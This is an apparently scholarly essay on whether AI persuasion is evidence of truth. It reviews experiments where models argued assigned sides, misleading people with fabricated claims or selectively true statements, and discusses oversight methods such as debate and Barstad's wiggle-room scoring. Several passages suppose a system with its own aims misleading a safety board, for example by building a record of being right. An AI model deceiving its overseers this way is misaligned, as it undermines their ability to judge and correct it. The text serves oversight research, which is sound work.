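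Ordinary facts can create the same difficulty if they could not easily have been different. Hirvelä describes Fred, who is colour-blind and believes that a frog is green. All the frogs in the area are green because of how they evolved, so he could not easily have been wrong about this one. Likewise, if lifting the limit is safe because of something basic about the system's design, the board could not easily have believed *falsely* that it was safe, even if it had decided by tossing a coin. A captured board would therefore meet a narrow version of the safety condition.

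Counting other beliefs solves the problem for Fred, who could easily have taken something red for green, but it does not always work. In an example from Zalabardo, Roger has a friend who says he works for MI6, the British intelligence service. The friend wrongly believes that MI6 secretly keeps living human brains in vats, and to hide this he tells Roger that it doesn't. Roger believes him and is right, because the friend's attempt to deceive him cancels out the friend's mistake. Roger's belief still counts as safe, because brains in vats are not a nearby possibility and his friend reliably tells him the truth about everything else.

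In *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, Zhao compares Roger with the pupils of Stella, a creationist teacher based on an example by Jennifer Lackey. Stella does not believe in evolution, but she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable sources and teaches that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school also requires her to say that she believes what she teaches. Zhao thinks that her pupils know what she has taught them, and that Roger was just lucky.

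Zhao argues that safety cannot support both verdicts, because Roger's belief and the pupils' belief are either both safe or both unsafe. The only error Roger could easily have made is the false belief that his friend believes what he says, and Stella's pupils could just as easily have made the same error about her.

The chances h and l do separate the two cases. Roger's friend would have denied that MI6 keeps brains in vats whether or not it did, so h and l are about equal and his word is no evidence. Stella would have taught something else if the evidence had supported it, so for her h is much higher than l. Sensitivity also separates the cases, and *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* uses it to explain why a true belief acquired from a deceiver can fall short of knowledge. Neither explanation depends on whether the speaker is sincere, so the board can ask whether the facts determined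 an AI system's side and leave aside the difficult question of whether the system believes what it argues.

Basic moral principles may be necessary truths as well. If it is wrong to torture people for fun, it is hard to describe a world in which it would be right. Suppose a system persuades someone of a less obvious principle of this kind, and she later learns how the system came to argue for it. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020), in *Modal Security*, propose a rule for such discoveries. Evidence that does not count directly against a belief's truth can undermine the belief only if it gives the person reason to think the belief is unsafe or insensitive. If the rule is correct, several influential arguments against the existence of objective moral and mathematical facts seem to fail.

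The rule gives a sensible result if she learns that a coin toss decided which side the system argued. The system could easily have persuaded her of a false principle, so her belief is unsafe and she should doubt it. Suppose instead she learns that a company had the system argue for this principle because it was good for business, and would have done the same in every nearby world. If the principle is a necessary truth, her belief is trivially sensitive, and she could not easily have come to believe its opposite. She might still reasonably feel less confident, because the company would have promoted the principle whether it was true or false. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that some rules of this kind are too strong because they do not allow for some clear cases of undermining.

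In her case h equals l, so only a and b can provide evidence. To measure b, someone would have to count how often the system persuades people of false moral principles, and people disagree about which principles are false.

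## Whether truth helps a skilled persuader: experiments with assigned sides

Researchers can assign an AI model a side to argue and count how many people it convinces. This lets them measure whether a persuader does worse when arguing for false claims, at least for the particular systems and listeners they test.

Experimenters have to assign the sides, because persuaders who choose their own tend to argue for what they believe. Suppose a group of honest experts convinces listeners of 90 true claims and 10 false ones. The listeners may have resisted false claims, or the experts may rarely have argued for any. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by assigning sides regardless of what is true or what the persuader believes. If they also choose at random who hears the true side, those listeners will on average be no more gullible than the ones who hear the false side.

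The ideal experiment would keep the persuader's side fixed and change the facts, but experimenters can't change whether there was a plot to kill President Kennedy. Instead, they use many claims, some true and some false, with listeners who don't know which are which. The persuaders' success rates with true and false claims then estimate a and b, the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

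*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,724 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. Each participant then had a text conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

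Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all of its safeguards, and the instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by an average of 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by an average of 12.1 points when the model argued against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 22 percent of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 percent. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent.

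Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. Belief rose by 11.9 points or fell by 12.9, depending on which side the model was assigned, and the gap between the two effects was again not significant (p = 0.47).

Participants also thought better of the AI when it argued for the conspiracy theory. In Study 1 they rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 when it argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. This should worry the board members if they take the quality of the system's arguments as a sign that it is right.

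But truth may have helped with the largest changes of mind. In Study 1, 16 percent of participants who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, while 8 percent of those who heard the case for it moved that far (p < 0.001). Smaller shifts were more common among people who heard the case for the theory. So the size of a shift may be evidence even if the average shift is not. If a conversation moves someone by 40 points or more, the likelihood ratio in favour of her new view is 16/8, or 2, which would raise its probability from 50 percent to 67 percent.

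One reason for caution about that figure is that Costello and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the data. Another is that the true side nearly always denied a plot, so the comparison is also between talking people out of a theory and talking them into it. It may be easier to make someone drop a half-believed theory than to make them certain of it, whether or not it is true. Some conspiracy theories are also true, although the researchers used them to stand in for false claims.

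### Questions with known answers

Questions with a known right answer avoid this problem, because the right answer can be "yes" to one and "no" to the next. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 such questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. One was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car accelerating forwards (it moves forwards). The questions were hard enough that the students in the first experiment got only 49 percent right.

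The four experiments followed the same steps:

1. Each participant answered all 30 questions and said how confident they were in each answer.
2. They discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and then answered again. The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for.
3. On the first four questions, the adviser built up a record. Depending on the experiment and the group, it was right every time, half the time or never.
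4. On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's own answer, so every success was a change of mind.

In Experiments 1 and 4, the fifth question was picked at random to be one the participant had got right or one they had got wrong. The adviser was therefore right about half the time, so a listener who knew nothing else would have a prior of 50 percent that the adviser was right. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

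Experiment 1 had 123 students and used GPT-4.5. Its fifth question was one the participant was very unsure about, with an average confidence of 21 percent. Experiment 4 had 263 listeners from the general public, whose average confidence on the fifth question was 90 percent. Their adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows the results for the fifth question. The success rates and p-values come from Jones and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their figures.

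| Persuader | Success when arguing for the true answer | Success when arguing for the false answer | p-value | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a convinced listener is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with unsure listeners (Experiment 1) | 76% | 82% | 0.46 | 0.93 | 48% |
| GPT-5, with confident listeners (Experiment 4) | 78% | 63% | 0.06 | 1.24 | 55% |
| Another participant, with confident listeners (Experiment 4) | 65% | 33% | 0.001 | 1.97 | 66% |

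In Experiment 1, being convinced by GPT-4.5 gave a listener no evidence about the right answer. Being convinced by GPT-5 was weak evidence at best, and being convinced by a person was better evidence. A board member who thinks a claim is 20 percent likely to be true would move to 24 percent using GPT-5's likelihood ratio and to 33 percent using the human one.

Each row is based on only about 120 to 140 conversations, so the ratios are uncertain. If we treat the conversations as independent, the plausible range is roughly 0.8 to 1.1 for GPT-4.5, 1.0 to 1.5 for GPT-5, and 1.3 to 2.9 for the human persuaders. We also can't conclude from the table that truth helps people more than it helps AI, because the difference between the two truth advantages in Experiment 4 was not significant (p = 0.27).

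The earlier table used an invented figure, with the odds of success always four times as high for a true claim as for a false one. The results of Experiment 4 can replace it. The odds there were about 3.8 times as high for human persuaders and 2.1 times as high for GPT-5.

### Why false answers were harder to defend

The human persuaders had trouble arguing for things they didn't believe. They had answered the same questions before the experimenters assigned them a side. When they argued for their original answer, they succeeded 56 percent of the time if it was true and 43 percent if it was false, a difference that was not significant. When they argued against their original answer, they succeeded 74 percent of the time if they were defending the truth and 26 percent if they were defending a falsehood. So much of the human truth advantage may come from people being poor liars. An AI system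 that can argue fluently for anything would not have this weakness.

GPT-4.5 had a different weakness in that it sometimes gave up. One question was about when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The answer is day 9, but most people first think of day 5. When GPT-4.5 had to defend day 5, it conceded in 54 percent of conversations. Across all four experiments, the AI advisers conceded in 8 percent of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, and only once in 1,467 conversations where they had to defend a true one.

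GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because Jones and colleagues had dropped the questions that caused the most concessions. But on the questions they kept, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of the conversations where it argued for a false answer, so GPT-5 was also less likely to concede. The truth advantage therefore depends partly on how readily the persuader concedes.

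Some of the advantage seems to come from the argument itself. In Experiment 3, some participants saw only a message saying which answer was correct, without reasons. Among those who got no feedback, the message changed their minds 25 percent of the time when it was true and 32 percent when it was false. A conversation changed people's minds 81 percent of the time when the AI argued for the truth and 48 percent when it didn't. This fits the critics' view that a listener can learn something from the content of an argument. But the evidence is mixed, because on the first question the gap in conversations was only 65 percent to 59 percent, which could easily be chance.

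### Listeners who already know something

Jones and colleagues combined 677 AI conversations from the four experiments, using only those in which the adviser's record could not explain a difference in success between true and false answers. The AI advisers succeeded 81 percent of the time with true answers and 71 percent with false ones (p = 0.011). That is a likelihood ratio of 1.14, so being persuaded should raise someone's confidence that the answer is true only from 50 percent to 53 percent. Truth helped much more when listeners were confident.

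The table shows what their statistical model predicts for listeners with different levels of confidence in their original answer. The ratios are again calculated from the published figures.

| Listener's confidence in her original answer | AI's success if she was wrong | AI's success if she was right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1.01 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 1.28 |

People who were confident and right were harder to persuade than people who were unsure, but those who were confident and wrong gave way almost as easily as the unsure. A likely explanation is that someone who is right for good reasons can use those reasons to find the flaw in a false argument, while someone who is wrong has no comparable reasons to reject a true one.

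This is somewhat encouraging for the board, most of whose members arrived sceptical. If they were right to be sceptical, and knew why, they should have been harder for the system to persuade. But the ratio is still small at 90 percent confidence, and 45 percent of the answers that participants gave with at least that much confidence were wrong.

### When listeners have money at stake

The participants in those experiments earned nothing for being right, so they may not have tried very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 quiz takers for correct answers. Their paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, is a later version of one by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues. Some participants took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, or with a person who earned money for persuading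 them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

Quiz takers agreed with Claude 89 percent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 46 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Truth's persuasive advantage only partly explains this gap, because many of them would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right.

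The next table therefore compares accuracy with and without a persuader. It includes a follow-up study that used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The last column is the average of the two before it, because each quiz taker heard the true side about half the time.

| Persuader | Accuracy of people who took the quiz alone | Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Average with a persuader |
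|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| Human persuaders | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for falsehood. As Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70 percent right have more room to get worse than to get better, so the larger drop doesn't show that falsehood had the advantage. Claude's gain was about 41 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, while its loss was about 22 percent of the answers that would otherwise have been right. By that measure, truth helped, although people may also have been less attached to their wrong answers.

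The last column matters most for a quiz taker. People who listened to a persuader with a randomly assigned side did no better than people who took the quiz alone, and those who listened to DeepSeek did several points worse. Even if truth gave the persuaders some advantage, listeners did not discount what they heard enough to benefit from that advantage.

Part of Claude's advantage over the human persuaders may come from its tone. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often, and persuaders who used them more won more agreement. Persuaders can use these words just as easily whichever side they are assigned.

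### Inventing evidence and misleading with the truth

A persuader who is free to lie can always find something to say. How much this matters depends partly on whether false statements persuade people better than true ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Several of these researchers also worked on the later comparison between AI and elite debaters. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, so the experiments cannot measure a truth advantage, but the researchers did check the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims.

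The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many factual claims. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. But the same instruction reduced the share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o from 78 to 62 percent. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

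The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the inaccuracies may arise because a model that makes many claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

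If so, lying helps a persuader mainly by letting him make up facts when he runs out of good ones. Someone defending a false claim will run out sooner than someone defending a true one, so forbidding invention should hurt the false side more.

Study 3 by Costello and colleagues tested this. It again used the ordinary GPT-4o, but told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", whichever side it was on. Arguing against a conspiracy theory lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before. Arguing for one raised belief by only 4.8 points, less than half as much as in Study 2, and the difference between the two sides was now statistically significant (p < 0.001).

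Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which GPT-4o did not really argue for the theory. In these, it often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The averages imply that when it did argue for the theory, belief rose by about 8 points. That was still smaller than the reduction it produced when arguing against the theory (p = 0.038), so truth had an advantage even when the model argued as assigned.

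But 8 points is a lot for a persuader who may only use accurate claims to defend a theory that is probably false. An automated fact-checker gave GPT-4o's individual claims an average of 90 out of 100 when the model argued for the theories and 91 when it argued against them. Costello and colleagues think GPT-4o was misleading people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. It can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out their context, or putting two true statements side by side so that they seem connected. The system could do the same by telling the board that none of the changes it proposed last year caused an accident, which a fact-checker would confirm, without adding that engineers had rejected the dangerous ones.

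In all three studies, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points respectively.

The instruction to be accurate worked because GPT-4o largely followed it. The board could give its system the same instruction, but if the system has its own aims, the members cannot assume it will comply.

### Learning from a persuader's record

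The other experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that a board that has dealt with the same system many times can learn how far to trust it only if someone tells the board when the system was wrong. The table shows how often the AI won the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback after each conversation? | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
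|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unsure listeners) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (unsure listeners) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (listeners confident and right) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (listeners confident and right) | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. The difference in the last row is not significant. Even with feedback, the students in Experiment 1 followed the adviser with the worst record 61 percent of the time, although they later rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They also could not tell whether it had made honest mistakes or tried to mislead them.

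Trusting an adviser because of its good record is also risky. In Experiment 3, the AI argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question regardless of its earlier answers, to listeners who had started out right and very confident. When the AI had a perfect record, it still talked 67 percent of them out of the correct answer. A system could therefore prepare the board to accept one particular mistake by being right about everything the board could check.

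Liu and colleagues found more learning. The rate at which quiz takers followed Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while they followed its right advice about as often as before. When people stayed at least 80 percent sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they agreed with Claude 61 percent of the time afterwards, instead of 73 percent. People who know some of the answers can thus supply their own feedback. Playing for money may also have helped the quiz takers learn.

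Feedback can even undo a conviction after it has formed. Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory that it had misled them, then gave them a second conversation in which an AI corrected the false claims. In Study 1, belief fell 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 2, it fell 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below that level. Nobody knows how much of the drop came from the corrections and how much from the announcement that the first AI had been dishonest. The board would get such an announcement only if someone already knew that the system was wrong.

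### Stronger persuaders and expert listeners

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5 from its API, and GPT-5, the newest, dates from August 2025. The results show that these models could already convince many people of false claims, but not how large the truth advantage is for today's systems.

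Arguing for the truth may give more capable models a smaller advantage. GPT-5 never conceded, and when it defended false answers it used misleading statements in 84 percent of conversations, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Suppose a newer model keeps GPT-5's advantage in Experiment 4, with odds of success 2.1 times as high for true claims, but can convince people of 95 percent of false ones. It would then succeed with about 97.5 percent of true claims, and the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.03, so a board member who started at 20 percent should stay at about 20 percent. But a more capable model might also explain true answers better, and nobody has yet compared weaker and stronger models on the same questions with equally confident listeners.

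It is also unclear whether the AI advisers did better with true answers because they were true. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer the questions correctly when they weren't assigned a side, so the true answer was the one they would have given anyway. Jones and colleagues warn that an AI may be more persuasive when it argues for what it would otherwise say. On a question that the AI gets wrong, arguing for the true answer might then give it no advantage, or even put it at a disadvantage. The human results are more reassuring, since people argued for true answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57 percent) as when they had got it right (55 percent).

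Much less is known about expert listeners. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more answers right in those subjects and were more confident, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade. But only 3 percent of the self-ratings were "advanced", so these results are weak evidence about professional engineers.

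The conversations were also short. In Experiment 1 they averaged just over a minute, while the board has an afternoon, documents to read and nine colleagues to consult. More time would let the members check more of the argument, but it would also let the system say more. To find out which matters more, researchers could do what none of these experiments did and give engineers an afternoon to examine each of a set of technical claims, while a current model argues for a side chosen by coin toss. The researchers would need to know beforehand whether each claim was true.

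## How to estimate whether the opposite case would have convinced

Experiments that assign persuaders a side measure how often they succeed on average. The board member wants to know about one of her own convictions, and people who disagree about the test also disagree about whether anyone can run it on a single case. The system never argued the other side to her, so she has to estimate whether it would have convinced her.

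### Why imagining the opposite case is a poor guide

She could ask the system for the other speech now, but she has already heard the first one. An hour ago the system gave her replies to many of the points against lifting the limit, so the opposite case may seem weaker than it would have at noon. It may also seem stronger because it came last. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between pairs of AI models, and in five of the six pairings an AI judge strongly favoured whichever model spoke second. This may be largely because the second speaker could answer the first and had the final word. Human listeners may behave differently, but the member can't tell how much the order has affected her.

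If she only imagines the speech, it will probably be too weak, because she is limited to arguments she can think of herself, and the system won her over this afternoon with arguments she hadn't thought of. A more anxious member could make the opposite mistake and imagine an irresistible speech that the trial records would not have supported.

Being methodical may not help much. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess whether a child's statement in a sexual abuse case was credible. They randomly told each participant that the defence, the lawyers on the child's side or the court had hired them. Half the participants then used a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst lists the rival explanations, checks every piece of evidence against each one in a grid, and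 prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

Which side hired people made no significant difference to their credibility ratings, but it did affect which evidence they stressed. Those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the child's side did, and the grid did not significantly reduce this difference. The comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, but with less structure, so the experiment shows only that the extra structure didn't help. But Otzipka and Volbert describe earlier experiments in which telling people to consider both sides, or giving them alternative scenarios, did little or nothing to correct such a slant.

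The board therefore needs to know how people respond to the opposite case when they have not heard the first one.

### Splitting the board before anyone is briefed

A board that plans ahead can use its own members:

1. Each of the ten members writes down how likely she thinks it is that lifting the limit is safe.
2. A random draw picks five members to hear the case for lifting the limit and five to hear the case for keeping it.
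3. Fresh copies of the system, with the same files and no memory of other conversations, talk to each member separately.
4. Each member writes down her new probability before she talks to the others.

This answers the board member's question almost exactly as asked, because the facts stay the same and only the side being argued changes. The draw also makes it unlikely that all the gullible members end up in one group. But a test with five people can't show much.

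Suppose the case for keeping the limit convinces all five members who hear it. If every success rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, then after n successes in n attempts the chance that the true rate is below x is

x^(n + 1)

For five members, this chance is 5 percent when x is the sixth root of 0.05, or about 0.61. So if all five are convinced, the board can be 95 percent sure that the system's success rate with the opposite case is at least 61 percent. If none are convinced, the board can be 95 percent sure that the rate is at most 39 percent.

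| Listeners who hear the opposite case | 95% lower limit on its success rate if all are convinced | 95% upper limit if none are convinced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 61% | 39% |
| 20 | 87% | 13% |
| 100 | 97% | 3% |

Mixed results are less informative. If three of the five are convinced, the success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 85 percent. The members also have to listen separately. If they listen together and the most respected member is convinced, the others may follow her, and the board learns little more than it would from a single listener.

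### What a second listener adds

To judge whether lifting the limit is safe, the board needs to know how much more often the system convinces people when its side is true than when its side is false. The success rate for the opposite case isn't enough, however precise it is. Suppose that, whichever side it argues, the system convinces a listener 90 percent of the time when that side is true (a = 0.9) and 60 percent of the time when it is false (b = 0.6). Being convinced once then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which raises a member's probability that the system's side is true from 20 percent to 27 percent.

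Suppose one member hears the case for lifting the limit, another hears the case for keeping it, and their reactions are independent. If lifting the limit is safe, the chance that only the first member is convinced is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent. If it is dangerous, the chance is 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percent. The table gives all four outcomes.

| Which case convinces its listener | Chance if lifting the limit is safe | Chance if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is safe, starting from 20% |
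|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the case for lifting | 36% | 6% | 6 | 60% |
| Both cases | 54% | 54% | 1 | 20% |
| Neither case | 4% | 4% | 1 | 20% |
| Only the case for keeping | 6% | 36% | 1/6 | 4% |

A convinced member who learns that the opposite case convinced her colleague should go back to 20 percent, as the strict view recommends. If the case did not convince her colleague, she should go up to 60 percent. She should expect the first result, because in this example the opposite case convinces a colleague about four times in five.

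More listeners help if they are independent. If the two groups are the same size, the ratio is 6 raised to the power of the difference between the numbers convinced by each case. If the case for lifting convinces all five of its listeners and the case for keeping convinces three, the ratio is 6², or 36, and the member should be 90 percent sure. But a false argument good enough to fool one engineer will probably fool her colleagues too, so ten members who hear the same two arguments provide less evidence than ten independent listeners would.

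The calculation also assumes that the two cases are equally easy to make. In an earlier example, the system won 90 percent of the time when it correctly argued that lifting the limit was safe, 80 percent when it argued this falsely, and 20 percent when it falsely argued that it was dangerous. Suppose it wins 30 percent of the time when it correctly argues that lifting the limit is dangerous. If only the case for lifting convinces its listener, the ratio is then about 1.3 instead of 6, because that outcome was likely whether or not lifting the limit was safe.

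### Matched outside panels

Most boards will think of the test only after the system has convinced them, when no member can hear the opposite case fresh. A board can still recruit outsiders with similar training, give them the files its members had at noon, and randomly assign each outsider to hear one of the two cases.

A panel estimates how people similar to the board members respond, so the organisers need to check how good the match is. They can do this with the panellists who hear the original case. If the system convinced all ten board members but convinces only four in ten of these panellists, the panel is harder to persuade than the board was. The opposite case might then fail with the panel even though it would have worked on the board. Panellists may respond differently because they have less at stake, or because they didn't spend the afternoon with colleagues who were changing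 their minds.

With panels, unlike with a split board, the organisers can also change the facts. They can write a second set of trial records in which the software changes cause serious failures, and have the system argue from those records for lifting the limit. The share of panellists it convinces estimates b for the board's own question. Combined with the success rate from records in which the changes are safe, this share gives the likelihood ratio the board needs.

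The estimate is only as good as the invented records. If the failures in them are obvious, the system will do badly, but the board is worried about dangers that are hard to see. The organisers would also have to tell the panellists afterwards that the records were false.

### Carrying over success rates from known questions

The board can avoid inventing facts by running its own experiment with assigned sides, using old proposals whose results engineers have since established.

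This takes many conversations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two success rates p and q at the usual 5 percent threshold, the number needed for each is roughly

7.85 × (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / (p − q)²

The table applies this to three pairs of rates: one for human persuaders and one for GPT-5, both with confident listeners in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and one projected for a stronger model.

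| Persuader | Success with true claims | Success with false claims | Conversations needed per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 65% | 33% | about 35 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | about 140 |
| A stronger model (projection) | 97.5% | 95% | about 900 |

If each conversation takes an engineer a whole afternoon, measuring GPT-5's truth advantage would use up about 280 afternoons.

Existing experiments can be a starting point. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the single-adviser condition, which researchers call consultancy, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned statement in each pair, and a person with no expertise in the subject could question it. Before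 the conversation, 51 percent of participants chose the true statement, and afterwards 49 percent did.

If Claude argued for true and false statements equally often, final accuracy of 49 percent means that people ended up agreeing with it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so their agreement was almost no evidence of the right answer. But this was one of five conditions that split 507 participants, so the real difference between those two rates of agreement could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction.

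Applying such a figure to the board is harder, because the board's question, members and meeting length must be similar enough to those in the experiment. The board can improve the match by using its own members as listeners and asking about software changes, but the questions with known answers are likely to be the easier ones. If engineers could find out within a year that a past change was dangerous, its dangers may also have been easier to spot at the time.

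Assigning sides creates another problem, because the system may have chosen its own side at the real meeting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares AI advisers that choose which answer to argue for with advisers that are assigned one. The judges, which were weaker AI models, did about equally well in both cases when the adviser argued for the right answer. When it argued for the wrong one, they did worse if the adviser had chosen it. A plausible reason is that an able model chooses a wrong answer mostly on hard questions, where that answer also looks right to the judge. A board that measures b with assigned sides may therefore underestimate how convincing the system's own mistakes are. If b is 80 percent for those mistakes instead of 60, a ratio of 1.5 falls to about 1.1.

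Jones and colleagues' warning that a model may argue better for the answer it would give anyway also has some support. In 2025, Carro and colleagues ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and disputed questions with no agreed answers. They first recorded which answer each of four models consistently gave, and all four were more persuasive when they argued for that answer. This can't be explained simply by those answers being true, but the AI judge may have shared the models' opinions.

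Oddly, when another AI compared individual arguments from these debates, it rated those against a model's own answer as clearer and more relevant. The board should therefore count how many people each case convinces rather than rely on someone's opinion of how well each is argued.

### Predicting how people would respond

Collecting hundreds of human judgements is slow, so researchers have tried to predict them with AI models. A board could use a model to simulate each member as they were at noon, present both cases to the simulations, and repeat this thousands of times for very little money.

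According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. Such a model might correctly predict that the case for lifting the limit is the easier one to make.

Predicting how a person's belief changes during a conversation is harder. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares simulated listeners with real people who reported their beliefs at several points while an AI tried to persuade them. On its scale of human-likeness, the reference score from real people is 80. Language models that were only told to play the listener scored 64, while a simulated listener that updated an explicit set of probabilities after every message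 scored 81. So simply asking a chatbot to pretend to be the board is a poor way to run the test.

Predictions about a particular person are less reliable still. Researchers build "digital twins" by giving a model someone's earlier survey answers and asking it to respond as that person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that describing people in more detail does not make these simulations faithful to individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a survey in which people predicted the results of five experiments, for both human participants and their digital twins. The predictions were consistently more accurate for the humans. A board therefore could not rely on its own sense of how people behave to notice when a simulation was going wrong.

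AI judges can also react to arguments differently from people, even when researchers give them human-like beliefs. A system that searches for the argument that most convinces a simulated board tends to find the simulation's mistakes, so its best argument may work on the simulation but not on the members, or the reverse. To rule this out, someone has to test those arguments on real people.

### Barstad's wiggle room

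Barstad, who writes about AI alignment, proposes using predicted judgements to test a standard of argument instead of a particular listener. A standard has wiggle room if arguments for contradictory conclusions can both meet it. If a persuasive enough system can write top-scoring arguments both that lifting the limit is safe and that it is dangerous, a top score is no reason to believe either conclusion.

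The procedure is meant for future systems far more capable than their reviewers, and works roughly as follows:

1. The system breaks its argument into small pieces. Each piece is either an assumption or a single step from stated assumptions to a conclusion, and a reviewer can assess it without knowing what the whole argument is for.
2. A separate AI predicts whether particular human reviewers would accept each piece, and how confidently. People check a sample of these predictions by asking real reviewers.
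3. A scoring rule combines the predictions into a mark for the whole argument. It can also take off marks for vague terms, long chains of reasoning or types of argument that often mislead people.
4. AI systems earn rewards for finding the highest-scoring argument they can for a claim, and equal rewards for finding the highest-scoring argument against it.
5. If both arguments score highly, the scoring rule has wiggle room. People, or other AI systems working within limits that people set, then tighten the rule and the search starts again.

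Barstad compares this to setting rules for a magician. A good magician can fool almost anyone, but it is much harder if he has to use the audience's own cup and ball, keep one hand behind his back, and let people film him from several angles in slow motion. Similarly, whether a system can mislead a board depends on which kinds of argument the board accepts.

Suppose engineers try a scoring rule on 100 yes-or-no questions with known answers. The system gets high marks for 90 of the true answers and 60 of the false ones, so a high mark has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. After they tighten the rule, 50 true answers and 2 false ones get high marks. The ratio is now 25, and a high mark would take the board member from 20 percent to 86. But the system's cases for half of the true answers no longer earn high marks. Barstad uses "reach" for the range of questions that a standard can settle, and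 expects that people may have to give up some reach to reduce wiggle room. Under a strict standard, the system might fail to make an acceptable case for either side of the board's question. The members would then at least know that argument alone could not settle it.

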